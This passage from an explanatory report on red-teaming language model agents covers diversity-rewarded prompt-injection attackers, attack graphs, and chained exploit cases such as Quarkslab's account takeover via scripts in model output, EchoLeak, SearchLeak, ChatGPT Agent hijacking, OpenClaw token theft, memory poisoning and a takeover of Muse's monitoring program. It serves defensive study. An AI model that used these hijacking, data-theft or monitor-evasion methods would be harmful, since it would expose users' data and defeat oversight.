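He and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the model on each collection. They tested the copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo with three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. One was static, and the other two were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per task. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to act as it would without the attack. The table gives the number of the 40 tasks in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent. The last column is for a third attacker, which the researchers designed themselves.

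| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave a weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only the first gap is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks and could easily be chance. The Llama comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, since PISmith found 1,783 attacks on that model and RL-Hammer found nearly as many, 1,671. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the counts don't estimate how often an ordinary task would fail.

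He and colleagues think the attackers kept reusing a few techniques. An attacker that learns to redirect the agent by claiming the user's task is already finished can keep earning rewards by repeating that claim across tasks. Both attackers had features meant to encourage variety, but those features measured differences in the text. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's developers had already seen it satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

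To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software then reduced the descriptions to 32 recurring components and represented each description as a mixture of a few of them. Another model graded, from 0 to 1, how well these components explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. As RL-Hammer's collection of attacks against Qwen3-4B grew, its score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's scores stagnated or drifted downward early in training. Both attackers were still finding attacks that worked, but few of these added a new technique.

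The researchers' own attacker gets an extra reward for novelty:

Novelty reward = success (1 or 0) × (1 − how well known techniques explain the attack)

A reworded version of an old trick therefore earns almost nothing extra. This attacker's score reached about 0.60 against Qwen3-4B. It also produced the largest collection, 8,299 attacks, and training on that collection gave the fewest hijacks in every row of the table. So a large collection is not a problem in itself. But the three attackers also differed in how they sampled attacks, and nobody has checked the grading model against human judgments. He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

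Some of the resistance may come from agents doing less. Supervised fine-tuning on PIPETTE's attacks cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40% to 30%, and fine-tuning on the other two collections cut it to about 16%. The full PIPETTE method is meant to avoid this by training the agent to look for instructions in what it has just read and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual pieces of the agent's output that would be more likely if someone had told the agent to ignore the injection. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. In tests on three models, adaptive searches hijacked at most 4 of the 40 tasks. The searches used a small model to write the attacks, so a stronger attacker might do better.

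*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) applies the result to marketing claims. If a vendor says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask how many were the same attack.

### From a technique to a cause

Grouping attacks by technique helps a developer choose training examples, but fixing the weaknesses may require different groups. Many techniques can share one cause, like the image-loading rule in Willison's example. Conversely, one injected email might leak data through an image in one interface and through a mail tool in another, and fixing the image rule would leave the mail tool exposed.

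A tester can separate such cases by changing one component at a time and replaying the hits. Comparing inputs can also help. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused requests for illegal content typed as text, but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. This suggests a weakness in the model's safety training for images, and a developer can act on that without knowing exactly what happens inside the model. For many jailbreaks, a tester may only be able to describe the conditions in which they work, not find the underlying cause.

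### How much of the sorting software can do

Reading PISmith's 7,132 attacks at one a minute would take about 119 hours, which is a strong reason to automate this work. Software can rerun hits, and Mu's results show that a better scoring procedure can remove most of the false hits. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a scorer that compares each response with a reference answer and sorts the failures by type. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model write a scoring guide for each goal from a plain description, which lets a team score goals that no existing classifier covers.

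Grouping by technique is also becoming a standard part of attack tools. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an automated attacker that reports the variety of its techniques as well as its success rate. The paper also points out that categories in existing lists of techniques overlap, so two tools could count the techniques in the same log differently.

Software has more trouble sorting hits when the log lacks the information it needs. A reference answer helps only if someone knows what a correct answer looks like, and grouping similar prompts won't reveal a missing permission check. Possible harm can be just as hard to see. In EchoLeak, the outside image address might have looked like a formatting fault. A tester who discards every minor hit could therefore discard a step in an attack path.

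## Combining weaknesses into one attack path

After sorting the hits, a tester has a list of confirmed weaknesses, but the list doesn't show which ones an attacker could use together. To find out, the tester asks what an attacker needs to use each weakness and what the attacker gains from it.

Security researchers call these preconditions and postconditions. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, 2002) illustrates them with rcp, a program that copies files between computers. To use rcp against a victim's machine, an attacker needs the program, the ability to run commands on a machine that has it, a network connection to the victim, and a setting on the victim's machine that trusts the attacker's. Afterwards, the attacker can put any file on the victim's machine, including programs for the next step. Only the trust setting looks like a weakness,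 so a list of flaws would leave out the other preconditions, which are ordinary facts about the network and the attacker.

### Working backwards from the harm

A tester who starts with the impact picks a harmful outcome, works out what an attacker would need just before it, and checks whether any confirmed weakness supplies that. The weakness will have its own preconditions, so the tester repeats the process for those. The search ends when the attacker needs only what they have from the start, such as a free account or the victim's email address.

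In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the team stole private user data by running code inside an application. The code had to call the application's own functions, so the team first identified those functions with prompt injections in a language that has little training data. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract the data.

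Sometimes the list of findings lacks a step the attacker needs, and the tester then knows what to look for next. An ordinary feature may provide that step. In EchoLeak, for example, the data left through a Teams service that the browser was supposed to allow.

Working backwards also saves effort, because the tester can ignore weaknesses that don't lead towards the chosen harm. But this method depends on choosing the right harm. A tester who thinks only about data theft, for example, won't find a path that ends in dangerous medical advice. Testers can also work forwards from an odd result and ask what it might make possible.

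### Attack graphs

A system may have many attack paths that share some steps. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) describes an attack graph as a diagram of all the paths that end with the intruder reaching a goal. The idea dates from the 1990s. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Swiler and Phillips, 1998) proposed software to draw such a diagram for a computer network. Each point, or node, is a stage of the attack, such as having full control of a particular machine. Each line, or edge, is an action that takes the attacker from one stage to another. The action can also be a victim's, such as unknowingly running a malicious program.

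The software needs a library of known attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. In one of Swiler and Phillips' examples, the attacker wants to gain an ordinary user's access to machine M. The attacker can't physically reach M, but can reach machine B and has a disc that will boot B.

The software first searches for attack steps that end in access to M. One is to start M from the disc, which the attacker can't do. Another is to log in remotely from a machine that M trusts, which could be A or B. The software then searches for ways to take over either machine and finds that the attacker can start B from the disc. This gives the attacker control of B, from which they can log in to M as a user whom M trusts.

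Swiler and Phillips contrast this with SATAN, a scanner of the time that checked each machine against a "laundry list" of known problems. Administrators could use SATAN to find what to fix, but it couldn't identify attacks that would do more harm in sequence than separately. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) makes the same point about modern scanners and describes an attack graph stored in a database for a language model agent to consult. In its case study, one database query returns an eight-step path, so finding a path is easy once the graph contains the right steps and conditions.

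Early red teams had to draw their graphs by hand. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing (2004) reproduce one from a red team at Sandia National Laboratories and describe such graphs as covering a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* says that drawing by hand becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes, and it introduces a way to generate the graphs with model checking. This technique explores the states a system can reach and reports any that break a rule, such as "the intruder never controls the database".

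Automatically generated attack graphs can become very large. Ammann and colleagues cite a test with five machines and eight kinds of attack that took two hours and produced 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Their method uses one node per fact about the system instead of one per combination of facts, so the same problem needs at most 229 nodes.

The saving relies on monotonicity, the assumption that nothing the attacker does rules out a later step. Ammann and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for most network attacks, though they leave out the possibility that the attacker gets caught. It may be less reasonable for a language model system. For example, a failed injection can stay in the conversation and affect the model's next answer, or the operator might suspend an account after too many strange requests.

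### Graphs of language model systems

An attack step can create a new weakness. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) describes a prompt injection that turns off an agent's input checks, after which a second attack passes in values that the checks would have blocked. A scan of the original system would find the checks working.

In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) adapted an existing attack graph tool to applications in which several agents pass work to one another. They tested it on an email responder and a trip planner. In the trip planner, one agent reads the request, another researches the destination, and a third writes the itinerary. In the attack, an instruction added to the request sends the research agent to the attacker's website. Hidden text on the site recommends a place the attacker chose, and the itinerary sends the traveller there.

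The tool drew this path correctly, but Gandhi and colleagues had already written rules for each step. The result shows that an attack graph can represent such an attack, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would discover one nobody had described. The tool also depends on a list of known model weaknesses, which had only 44 entries when the paper came out.

The rule for the first step has three conditions: the agent takes input from the user, its model has a known weakness, and nothing cleans the input. The rule doesn't cover how an attacker would get an instruction into someone else's request. Attackers who type it into their own request disrupt only their own holiday. Quarkslab, a security company, had the same problem on a real system.

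### Quarkslab's takeover of an administrator's account

Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned*, published in June 2026, describes a red team exercise against a customer's live production system. The testers started with a low-privileged account and took over an administrator's. To protect the customer, the article demonstrates the attack on a laboratory copy, a fictional medical assistant called FailMed AI. The copy uses a custom model because the original was no longer available.

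The medical details therefore describe the copy, and the customer's product may differ. The copy lets readers see how the steps fit together, but it can't show how readily the customer's model followed the testers' instructions. Quarkslab's account is the only evidence of what happened on the live system.

The live system didn't limit the number of prompts a user could send, so the testers could run a large set of ready-made attacks with the tool Spikee. In the results, they noticed that the model would include an image in its answer when prompted to, and that the interface displayed it. An attacker could use this to steal a summary of a patient's records through the image's web address, as in EchoLeak. But here the victim would have to enter the attacker's prompt, so the testers looked for an attack with a higher impact.

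They found that the interface would also display web page code containing JavaScript, a language that browsers run. Security researchers call this insecure output handling, which PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks* defines as passing a model's output to other software without sufficiently checking or cleaning it. The site also lacked an adequate content security policy, a set of rules about which scripts a browser may run. The testers could now run a script, but only in their own conversation.

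Next, Quarkslab's testers looked at the session cookie, which the browser sends with each request to prove that the user has logged in. Websites can mark a cookie HttpOnly, which, according to the web security organisation OWASP, stops scripts from reading it even if the page has a script injection flaw. This cookie wasn't marked HttpOnly, so the testers' script could steal a login session, but so far only their own.

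They still needed a way to run the script in someone else's browser. The application had no share button, but each conversation had a predictable web address. When a logged-in user opened one of these addresses, the server returned the conversation without checking who owned it. An attacker could plant the script in their own conversation and send the address to a victim. If the victim opened it while logged in, the script would send their cookie to the attacker, who could use the application as the victim. With an administrator's cookie, the attacker could take over the platform.

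| Weakness | What it allowed alone | What it lacked | What the next link supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface ran scripts in the model's output | Running a script in the attacker's own conversation | A way to take over a login session | A cookie that scripts could read |
| Scripts could read the session cookie | Nothing until a script ran on the page; then theft of the attacker's own session | Another user's browser | A conversation address that other users could open |
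| The server didn't check who owned a conversation | Reading other users' conversations | Control of another user's account | A logged-in victim who opened the link, which ran the script and sent the cookie |

The last step is a person's action. Quarkslab writes that one click by an administrator was enough, but doesn't report who opened the link or how many people the testers had to approach. Attack graphs for ordinary networks include the same kind of step. In Sheyner and Wing's example, an intruder can gain access to a Windows machine by persuading its user to visit a web page. A firewall doesn't prevent this if it lets people inside the network browse the web.

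The model's unpredictability probably mattered less because an attacker could keep asking in private until an answer contained the script, then send the victim a link to that conversation. The victim would open the saved answer, so the model wouldn't need to produce the script again.

### What Spikee found and what people added

Spikee can generate attacks, send them to an application, and score the responses. According to the tool's documentation, Reversec Labs' *Spikee*, one of its built-in datasets contains attacks that software can score by searching the response for a particular word or pattern, such as the code for an image. As with other scorers that read only text, a match doesn't show whether the user's browser loads the image.

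Quarkslab's testers benefited from other testers' experience when they ran Spikee's ready-made dataset and it turned up the clue. The tool came out of two years of testing companies' applications, according to 44CON's *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025), the summary of a conference talk. WithSecure's introduction to the tool, *Spikee*, describes stealing data through images as a common way to exploit language model applications.

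A model that repeats image code when asked is following an instruction, which is usually what its developer wants. The testers had to recognise from the image that the interface was treating the model's answer as part of the web page, and they then tried a script. Software could probably have taken this step too, since the conference summary lists script injection among the outcomes that Spikee's developers test for.

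The cookie and the missing ownership check were outside the model, so more prompts alone would probably not have revealed either, but other tools might have. GitLab's web scanner, for example, checks for cookies without the HttpOnly setting. The ownership check is harder to test automatically, because a tool needs information about who should be allowed to see each conversation. Even if separate tools had found every flaw, somebody would still have had to notice that the conversation address could carry the script to a victim.

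Quarkslab's testers also kept going after they had a result worth reporting. They wanted a higher impact, so they set the image route aside and pursued the script. An automated battery testing for data theft could have recorded the image as a success and moved on to the next attack.

Deciding which attack paths to drop takes judgment, because an unfinished path can look like a dead end. When the testers could steal only their own cookie, the attack was useless, but they knew exactly what was missing, and an application might plausibly provide it. If finishing the path had required breaking into the administrator's laptop, it would have made sense to stop.

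Quarkslab wrote its account afterwards as a clear sequence of discoveries. It didn't report how long each step took or how many other ideas failed. Nobody gave a program the same access for comparison, so although people made these connections, a capable agent might have made them too.

### Low scores and combined risk

Quarkslab describes the weaknesses it reports as modest individually but significant together. Many security teams argue more broadly that a company may leave a serious attack path open if it fixes only the flaws with high scores.

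The usual scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, the nonprofit that manages CVSS, explains in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* also warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

FIRST tells analysts to count only the harm they are confident an attacker can achieve. Suppose a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a certain request. If the analyst doesn't know of anywhere the attacker could use the password, the score should reflect only its disclosure. If the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine and can use the password to log in as the administrator, the score should reflect full control. A low score may therefore be correct for one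 flaw but leave out what an attacker could do by combining it with another.

The cookie in Quarkslab's test lacked the HttpOnly attribute. GitLab's *Sensitive cookie without HttpOnly attribute* rates this flaw's risk as "Low", which is reasonable when no hostile script can run on the page. In Quarkslab's attack path, the flaw let the attacker take over an administrator's session.

The missing ownership check is a much weaker example because it was already serious on its own. Anyone with an account could read other people's conversations, which in a medical product could include symptoms and diagnoses. An attacker could probably have gone through the predictable addresses one at a time, without a script or a victim's click. Quarkslab itself points out the privacy problem, so "modest" seems too mild. Fixing this flaw promptly would also have blocked the route to the administrator.

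Quarkslab doesn't publish scores for the separate weaknesses or for the complete path, so we can't tell how far a scoring system would have underestimated them. Accounts of successful attacks also can't show how often low-rated flaws combine. A company may have hundreds of such flaws that never become part of an attack, and treating all of them as urgent would delay more important repairs.

### Scoring a complete path

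FIRST offers some guidance on scoring several vulnerabilities together. In its example, one flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine do severe damage. Another lets an outsider run code on the machine with limited effects, if a user takes some action. An outsider can use the second flaw to get the access needed for the first. FIRST scores the combined attack as available to outsiders and severe, but still dependent on the user's action.

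FIRST's written rule is to combine the "least-restrictive" requirements with the worst impact. If an analyst applied this separately to every requirement, the user's action would disappear from the score, because the more damaging flaw doesn't need it. FIRST's example correctly keeps the user's action, because the outsider can't reach the more damaging flaw without first exploiting the other one, which requires that action.

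The same mistake would exaggerate Quarkslab's result. Reading another user's conversation required only an account, but taking over the administrator's session also required the administrator to open a link. A safer rule comes from the logic of attack graphs:

What the attacker still needs = the preconditions of every step − whatever earlier steps supplied

For Quarkslab's path, the remaining requirements are an ordinary account and a logged-in administrator who opens the link. FIRST also tells analysts to list the individual vulnerabilities and their scores beside the combined score, so that readers can see what it includes. This guidance is useful only after someone has noticed that the flaws connect.

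### When combining weaknesses adds nothing

Ammann and colleagues call an attack minimal if removing any step would leave a later step without something it needs. To check whether a weakness belongs in the path, testers can likewise remove it, on paper or in a test system, and see whether the attacker can still reach the goal.

The flaws an attack path needs depend on the attacker's goal. Quarkslab's attacker needed the script, the readable cookie and the missing ownership check to use an administrator's session from another computer, but only the missing ownership check to read another patient's conversation. A report that presented all three flaws as a path to the patient's conversation would make the attack look more sophisticated than it was.

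An attacker might also not need the cookie for some kinds of takeover. Clerk's *How HttpOnly cookies help mitigate XSS attacks* warns that protecting a cookie doesn't replace preventing script injection. A script running in an administrator's browser can often send requests as the administrator even if it can't read the cookie. If the cookie had been protected, Quarkslab's attacker might still have been able to change settings or create an account while the page was open. The readable cookie made it easier to steal the session and use it elsewhere.

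Two weaknesses may also give the attacker the same thing. In FailMed AI, both an image and a script could send medical data to an outside server. Both belong in the report because each needs its own fix, but an attacker who had taken the data through one would gain nothing by taking it again through the other.

Other weaknesses could be combined in theory but not in the real system. An attacker can't use a script flaw on a public help page to read the patient site's cookie if the browser keeps the two sites separate. Even when both flaws are on the same site, a filter or browser rule may stop data from passing between them, as a browser rule at first did in EchoLeak. A tester therefore needs to run the whole path in order on the real system, because confirming each step separately doesn't show that one leads to the next.

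## Demonstrations against deployed products

At one point Quarkslab's testers had a script that could steal a login session but no way to run it in anyone else's browser. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, were in a similar position in 2025 with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The product browses the web, runs code and reads from services such as Google Drive on a user's behalf. The testers had found two software flaws in it but thought both were useless to an attacker.

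### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Early access to the product helped CAISI's team understand its architecture, and the team red teamed it after its release that July. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the product's design seemed to prevent exploitation of either flaw. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that makes an agent work towards an attacker's goal. The complete attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

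OpenAI hasn't published details of the flaws, so outsiders can't check why hijacking the agent made them exploitable. Hijacking may have given the attacker access that the exploit required. Some flaws, for example, can be exploited only through a program already running on the right machine, and an attacker who hijacks an agent gains control of such a program.

OpenAI had measured the agent's resistance to prompt injection before launch. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model ignored irrelevant instructions and attempts at data theft in 99.5% of tests on artificial web pages. In a harder test, where the attack required the agent to fetch sensitive data through its visual browser, the model resisted 67% of the time. These figures are for the model without surrounding protections such as automated filters and limits on network access. The tests checked only whether the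 model obeyed the attacker, so they couldn't have revealed a flaw in the surrounding software.

CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the vulnerabilities. OpenAI mentions this in one sentence and doesn't explain whether the agent examined code, suggested where to look, or ran tests. OpenAI credits the combined attack to CAISI's team, whose members had expertise in both cybersecurity and agent security.

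NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the collaboration but refers readers to the companies' own posts for the results. The detailed evidence therefore comes from OpenAI, which makes the product. The company had some reason to play the attack down but still reported a serious impact. It also had a success to report, since it fixed the problem within one business day.

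The UK AI Security Institute tested a different part of the same product, its safeguards against biological misuse. Its team found universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, using both manual and automated attacks. By testing the whole product, the team also found configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

OpenAI gave these testers access to prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without some of the usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Real attackers wouldn't have these advantages, so the tests are better evidence that the weaknesses existed than that an outsider would have found them.

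### Microsoft's data theft and spoken scam

Microsoft's three-stage operation, which ended in the theft of private user data, also depended on the model's responses. In the first stage, the testers used prompts in a language with little training data to get the model to reveal the application's internal functions. Otherwise, they would have had to guess which functions the data-stealing script should call.

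Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the testers wrote the injections by hand, and they use the operation to argue against relying on gradient-based attacks. Those attacks use a model's internal calculations to decide how to change an input. They take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simpler methods often worked just as well.

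The choice of language may have helped because safety training covers some languages better than others. When the same team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, their safety behaviour carried over surprisingly well from English to the other three. The team left open whether it would carry over to languages with less data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the whole operation in two sentences. They don't name the application, give a success rate, or say whether the private data belonged to real customers or test accounts. The operation shows that hand-written prompts and ordinary code could form a complete attack path, but nobody outside Microsoft could repeat it.

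In another operation, the team tested whether a language model could run a scam by voice. They used a jailbreak to get the model to comply and gave it information about persuasion techniques. One tool converted a person's speech to text for the model, and another read its replies aloud in a realistic voice with an adjustable tone. The finished system could hold a spoken conversation without a human scammer.

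The demonstration proved that someone could build an automated scammer from readily available parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't report trying it on anyone outside the team. They list financial loss and identity theft as impacts, but these are potential harms that the team didn't observe. To learn how many people the system would fool, researchers would need an experiment with volunteers, preferably with human callers for comparison.

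### A year of testing agents

In June 2026, Microsoft reported what its red team had learned from 12 months of testing deployed agents. Many of the most damaging attack paths depended on first learning how the agent worked, such as which tools it had or how its memory operated, and the testers could often find this out just by asking. An attacker who knows an agent's tools can plan the next step instead of guessing, whereas when a simple chatbot reveals its system prompt, the main damage is usually to its developer's reputation.

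The testers also often combined indirect prompt injection with memory poisoning, which plants an attacker's instructions in an agent's long-term memory. Injection was their most reliable way in, and a single success could affect many later sessions. Safeguards that relied on human approval failed most consistently.

Some attacks built up over a session, with early material influencing the agent's later decisions even though no single step looked suspicious. A company has to analyse the whole session to detect such attacks, and most of the systems Microsoft tested had no way of doing so.

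In a public case from August 2026, researchers at the security company Varonis repeatedly asked the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot why it had blocked an action, and its answers revealed the system details they needed to get around the block, according to the United Nations University. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack, which Varonis named CoSnitch, also used persistent memory poisoning, and that Microsoft has fixed it. An automated scorer looking for harmful content would probably have passed Copilot's polite explanations of its security rules.

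Microsoft describes both injection and memory poisoning as occurring at "high frequency" but gives no figures for either. It also doesn't report how many agents it tested, how many attacks combined the two, or how much of the testing was automated. A red team can use these findings to decide what to test first, but not to estimate the chance that a particular agent is vulnerable.

### Fewer steps for the victim

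When the team at Aim Security began work on EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), they had no account in the target organisation and could only send an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how they kept reducing what the victim had to do.

In the first version, the victim had to click a link in Copilot's answer. An image needed no click, but the browser blocked requests to the researchers' server, so they searched the services it allowed. One of these, in Microsoft's document-sharing product SharePoint, could forward the request, but only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. After more of what Ravia calls "tedious digging", the team found the Teams service that required no action from the victim.

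The victim still had to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email while answering it. The researchers considered sending many altered copies of the text, each of which would match different questions. They tested the idea with an OpenAI model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and found that random changes to the characters could produce a quite different list. But they didn't know how Copilot's own retrieval worked, so they couldn't choose the right changes. Instead, they wrote one long email with sections on many workplace subjects, and Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate.

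That experiment is the only use of automation in Ravia's account, and it didn't contribute to the final attack. People found the flaws and worked out how to connect them. The attack could steal anything in the text Copilot was working with, including earlier messages and the files it had just retrieved. An attacker could ask for the most sensitive item but couldn't be sure what that text would contain.

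Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a live AI system. The theft was a demonstration, and their reconstruction relies on Aim's report, so it isn't independent confirmation. Willison (2025), in a blog post, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia considers it an advance because earlier attacks either required the user to direct the chatbot to the malicious material or let the attacker take only very limited data.

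A year later, Varonis used a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search to take data out of the product (*SearchLeak*, 2026). The attack began with a link to a real Microsoft address. The address contained a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. When a signed-in user clicked the link, Copilot searched the user's mailbox and put what it found into the web address of an image.

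Microsoft's software was supposed to turn any web page code in an answer into harmless text. It did this only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent the image request. The browser would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Bing, and Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address from Microsoft's own machines. Bing was already on the list of allowed domains that Ravia published in 2025.

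Varonis explains why the attack would have failed if any one of the three weaknesses had been missing, which makes SearchLeak a clear example of a minimal attack path. The company doesn't mention any automated discovery. Its researchers knew the first step, the trick with the search address, from an earlier attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and were surprised that it also worked on the enterprise product.

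In the published example, the attacker receives the subject line of an email, which includes a security code. Varonis says an attacker could also steal salary data, acquisition plans and meeting notes, because Copilot can search whatever the user can open. That is a reasonable inference from Copilot's permissions, but the example doesn't show the theft of a whole file. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824.

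### A code scanner and a researcher

Software had a larger documented role in an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can control its user's computer and read their messages. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes how the company's automated code scanner found the first flaw and a researcher at the company built the attack.

The scanner traced a sequence through three of OpenClaw's files. OpenClaw accepted a server address from a link and saved it, immediately connected to that server, and sent it the token that proves the user has logged in. Each operation looked safe in isolation, but together they gave the token to anyone who could get the user to open a malicious link. The scanner had therefore already done a little of the work of combining weaknesses, though only within one program's code.

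A stolen token alone wouldn't let an attacker reach most OpenClaw installations, because people usually run it on their own computer, where an outsider can't connect to it. The researcher found a second flaw that got around this. OpenClaw didn't check which website was trying to open a connection, so a malicious page could use the victim's own browser to reach the assistant and log in with the stolen token. The token came with administrator permissions, which let the attacker turn off OpenClaw's safeguards and run commands on the computer. The victim only had to visit the page. In the demonstration, the command just wrote a word to a file.

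depthfirst sells the scanner, so it has a reason to advertise what the scanner found. It still gives the researcher credit for the second flaw and the complete attack. It doesn't explain whether the scanner missed the second flaw or reported it less prominently. Another person independently reported the same bug, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official vulnerability record, links to a report from a second company. OpenClaw's developers fixed the problem by asking users to confirm before the program connects to a new server.

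The attacker didn't need to prompt the language model. Microsoft's red team had a similar result with an application that used AI to process video. An outdated video component let testers upload a malicious file that could make the server request internal resources. No defense against prompt injection would have stopped either attack. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

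### Who did the combining

The cases differ in how much the attacker needed at the start and how much help software gave the testers.

| Case | Attacker's starting point | Victim's action | Automation in the published account | Impact shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Not published | Not published | ChatGPT Agent helped find the flaws | Control of the agent's session and impersonation of the user |
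| Microsoft's three-stage operation | Could prompt the application and plant content | Not published | None described; testers wrote the injections by hand | Theft of private user data |
| EchoLeak | Could email an employee | Asks Copilot a related question | A test of text matching that the final attack didn't use | Theft of data available to Copilot |
| SearchLeak | Could send a link | Clicks the link while signed in | None described | Theft of an email's subject line |
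| OpenClaw | Controlled a web page | Visits the page | A scanner found the first flaw | Commands run on the victim's computer |

Software clearly helped in two of the five cases, both times by finding flaws. In all five, the published accounts credit people with the complete path. This fits the usual view that people are better than software at combining weaknesses, but the support is weak because no team reports asking a program to build the path and seeing it fail. Researchers also don't have to mention their tools, so someone who asked a language model to explain an unfamiliar browser rule might leave that out of the report.

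Reports from late 2026 describe more attacks of the same kind, but not how researchers found the flaws. In October, researchers at Parameter showed that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could let an attacker read the victim's private chats. According to The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026), ChatGPT isolated the small web pages that its model can create, but a mathematics library on the main page accepted messages from them without checking the sender. The messages could contain web page code, which let the attacker escape the isolated area. The researchers tested the attack between separate accounts and took a small part of a private chat.

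Meta's personal agent, Muse, had stronger protections. Each user's agent runs on its own cloud computer, and a separate monitoring program is supposed to check everything the agent sends out. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that researchers at NebuSec used a malicious page to extract a user's conversations and stored memories. They then combined flaws in the agent's browser and the Linux operating system to take over the whole cloud computer, including the monitoring program. They did not reach the shared server underneath or other users' machines.

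The evidence for these two attacks differs in strength. Parameter reports that OpenAI reproduced its attack and raised the severity to the highest level. NebuSec says that the Muse team fixed all the flaws, but as of November 21, 2026, Meta hadn't publicly confirmed the fixes or commented on the research.

### Failed attacks rarely get published

All these accounts end in a working attack, which is usually why somebody wrote them. Bullwinkel and colleagues had completed more than 80 operations but describe only five as case studies and mention a few others in passing. They chose examples to illustrate their lessons. Readers can't tell how many of the remaining operations found a serious attack path and how many found nothing important, so they can't estimate a success rate from the published cases.

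Reports on successful projects also tend to leave out the ideas that failed. Ravia is unusually open about the routes that didn't quite work, but even that account doesn't give the hours spent or the number of services the team checked. Without those figures, a company can't estimate how long a similar search of its own product should take, or judge when a team that has found nothing has looked hard enough.

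Commercial interests affect what people publish and how they describe it. Aim, Varonis and depthfirst all sell security products, and a dramatic attack is good advertising. Developers have reasons to publish less. OpenAI left specific attacks out of its ChatGPT Agent system card to avoid helping future attackers. Secrecy can protect users, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the published examples are typical.

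Researchers usually wait for a repair before they publish, so the published cases may overrepresent attacks that involve a fixable software flaw. A company can fix a missing check on its own servers and then let the researchers describe it. There may be no complete repair for an attack that relies on a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions.

One confirmed attack proves that an attack path existed in that product. It is much weaker evidence of how common such paths are, or of whether people find them more often than programs do, because unsuccessful searches by both go unreported. A red team could help by publishing how many products it tested, how long it spent on each, and which paths it abandoned, even if it kept the technical details private.

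Demonstrations can also be mistaken for real attacks. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports no public evidence that anyone was exploiting SearchLeak when Varonis disclosed it. But an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), describes the attack as "directly causing harm". A count of AI incidents that relied on this entry would include a theft that, based on the public evidence, happened only in a researcher's test.

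## How reliable and how serious a demonstrated attack is

One successful run is enough to prove that an attacker can extract an email's subject line from Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company deciding how fast to fix the flaw, or whether to switch off a feature in the meantime, also needs to know how often the attack works and how much harm it could do.

### The success rate of a path

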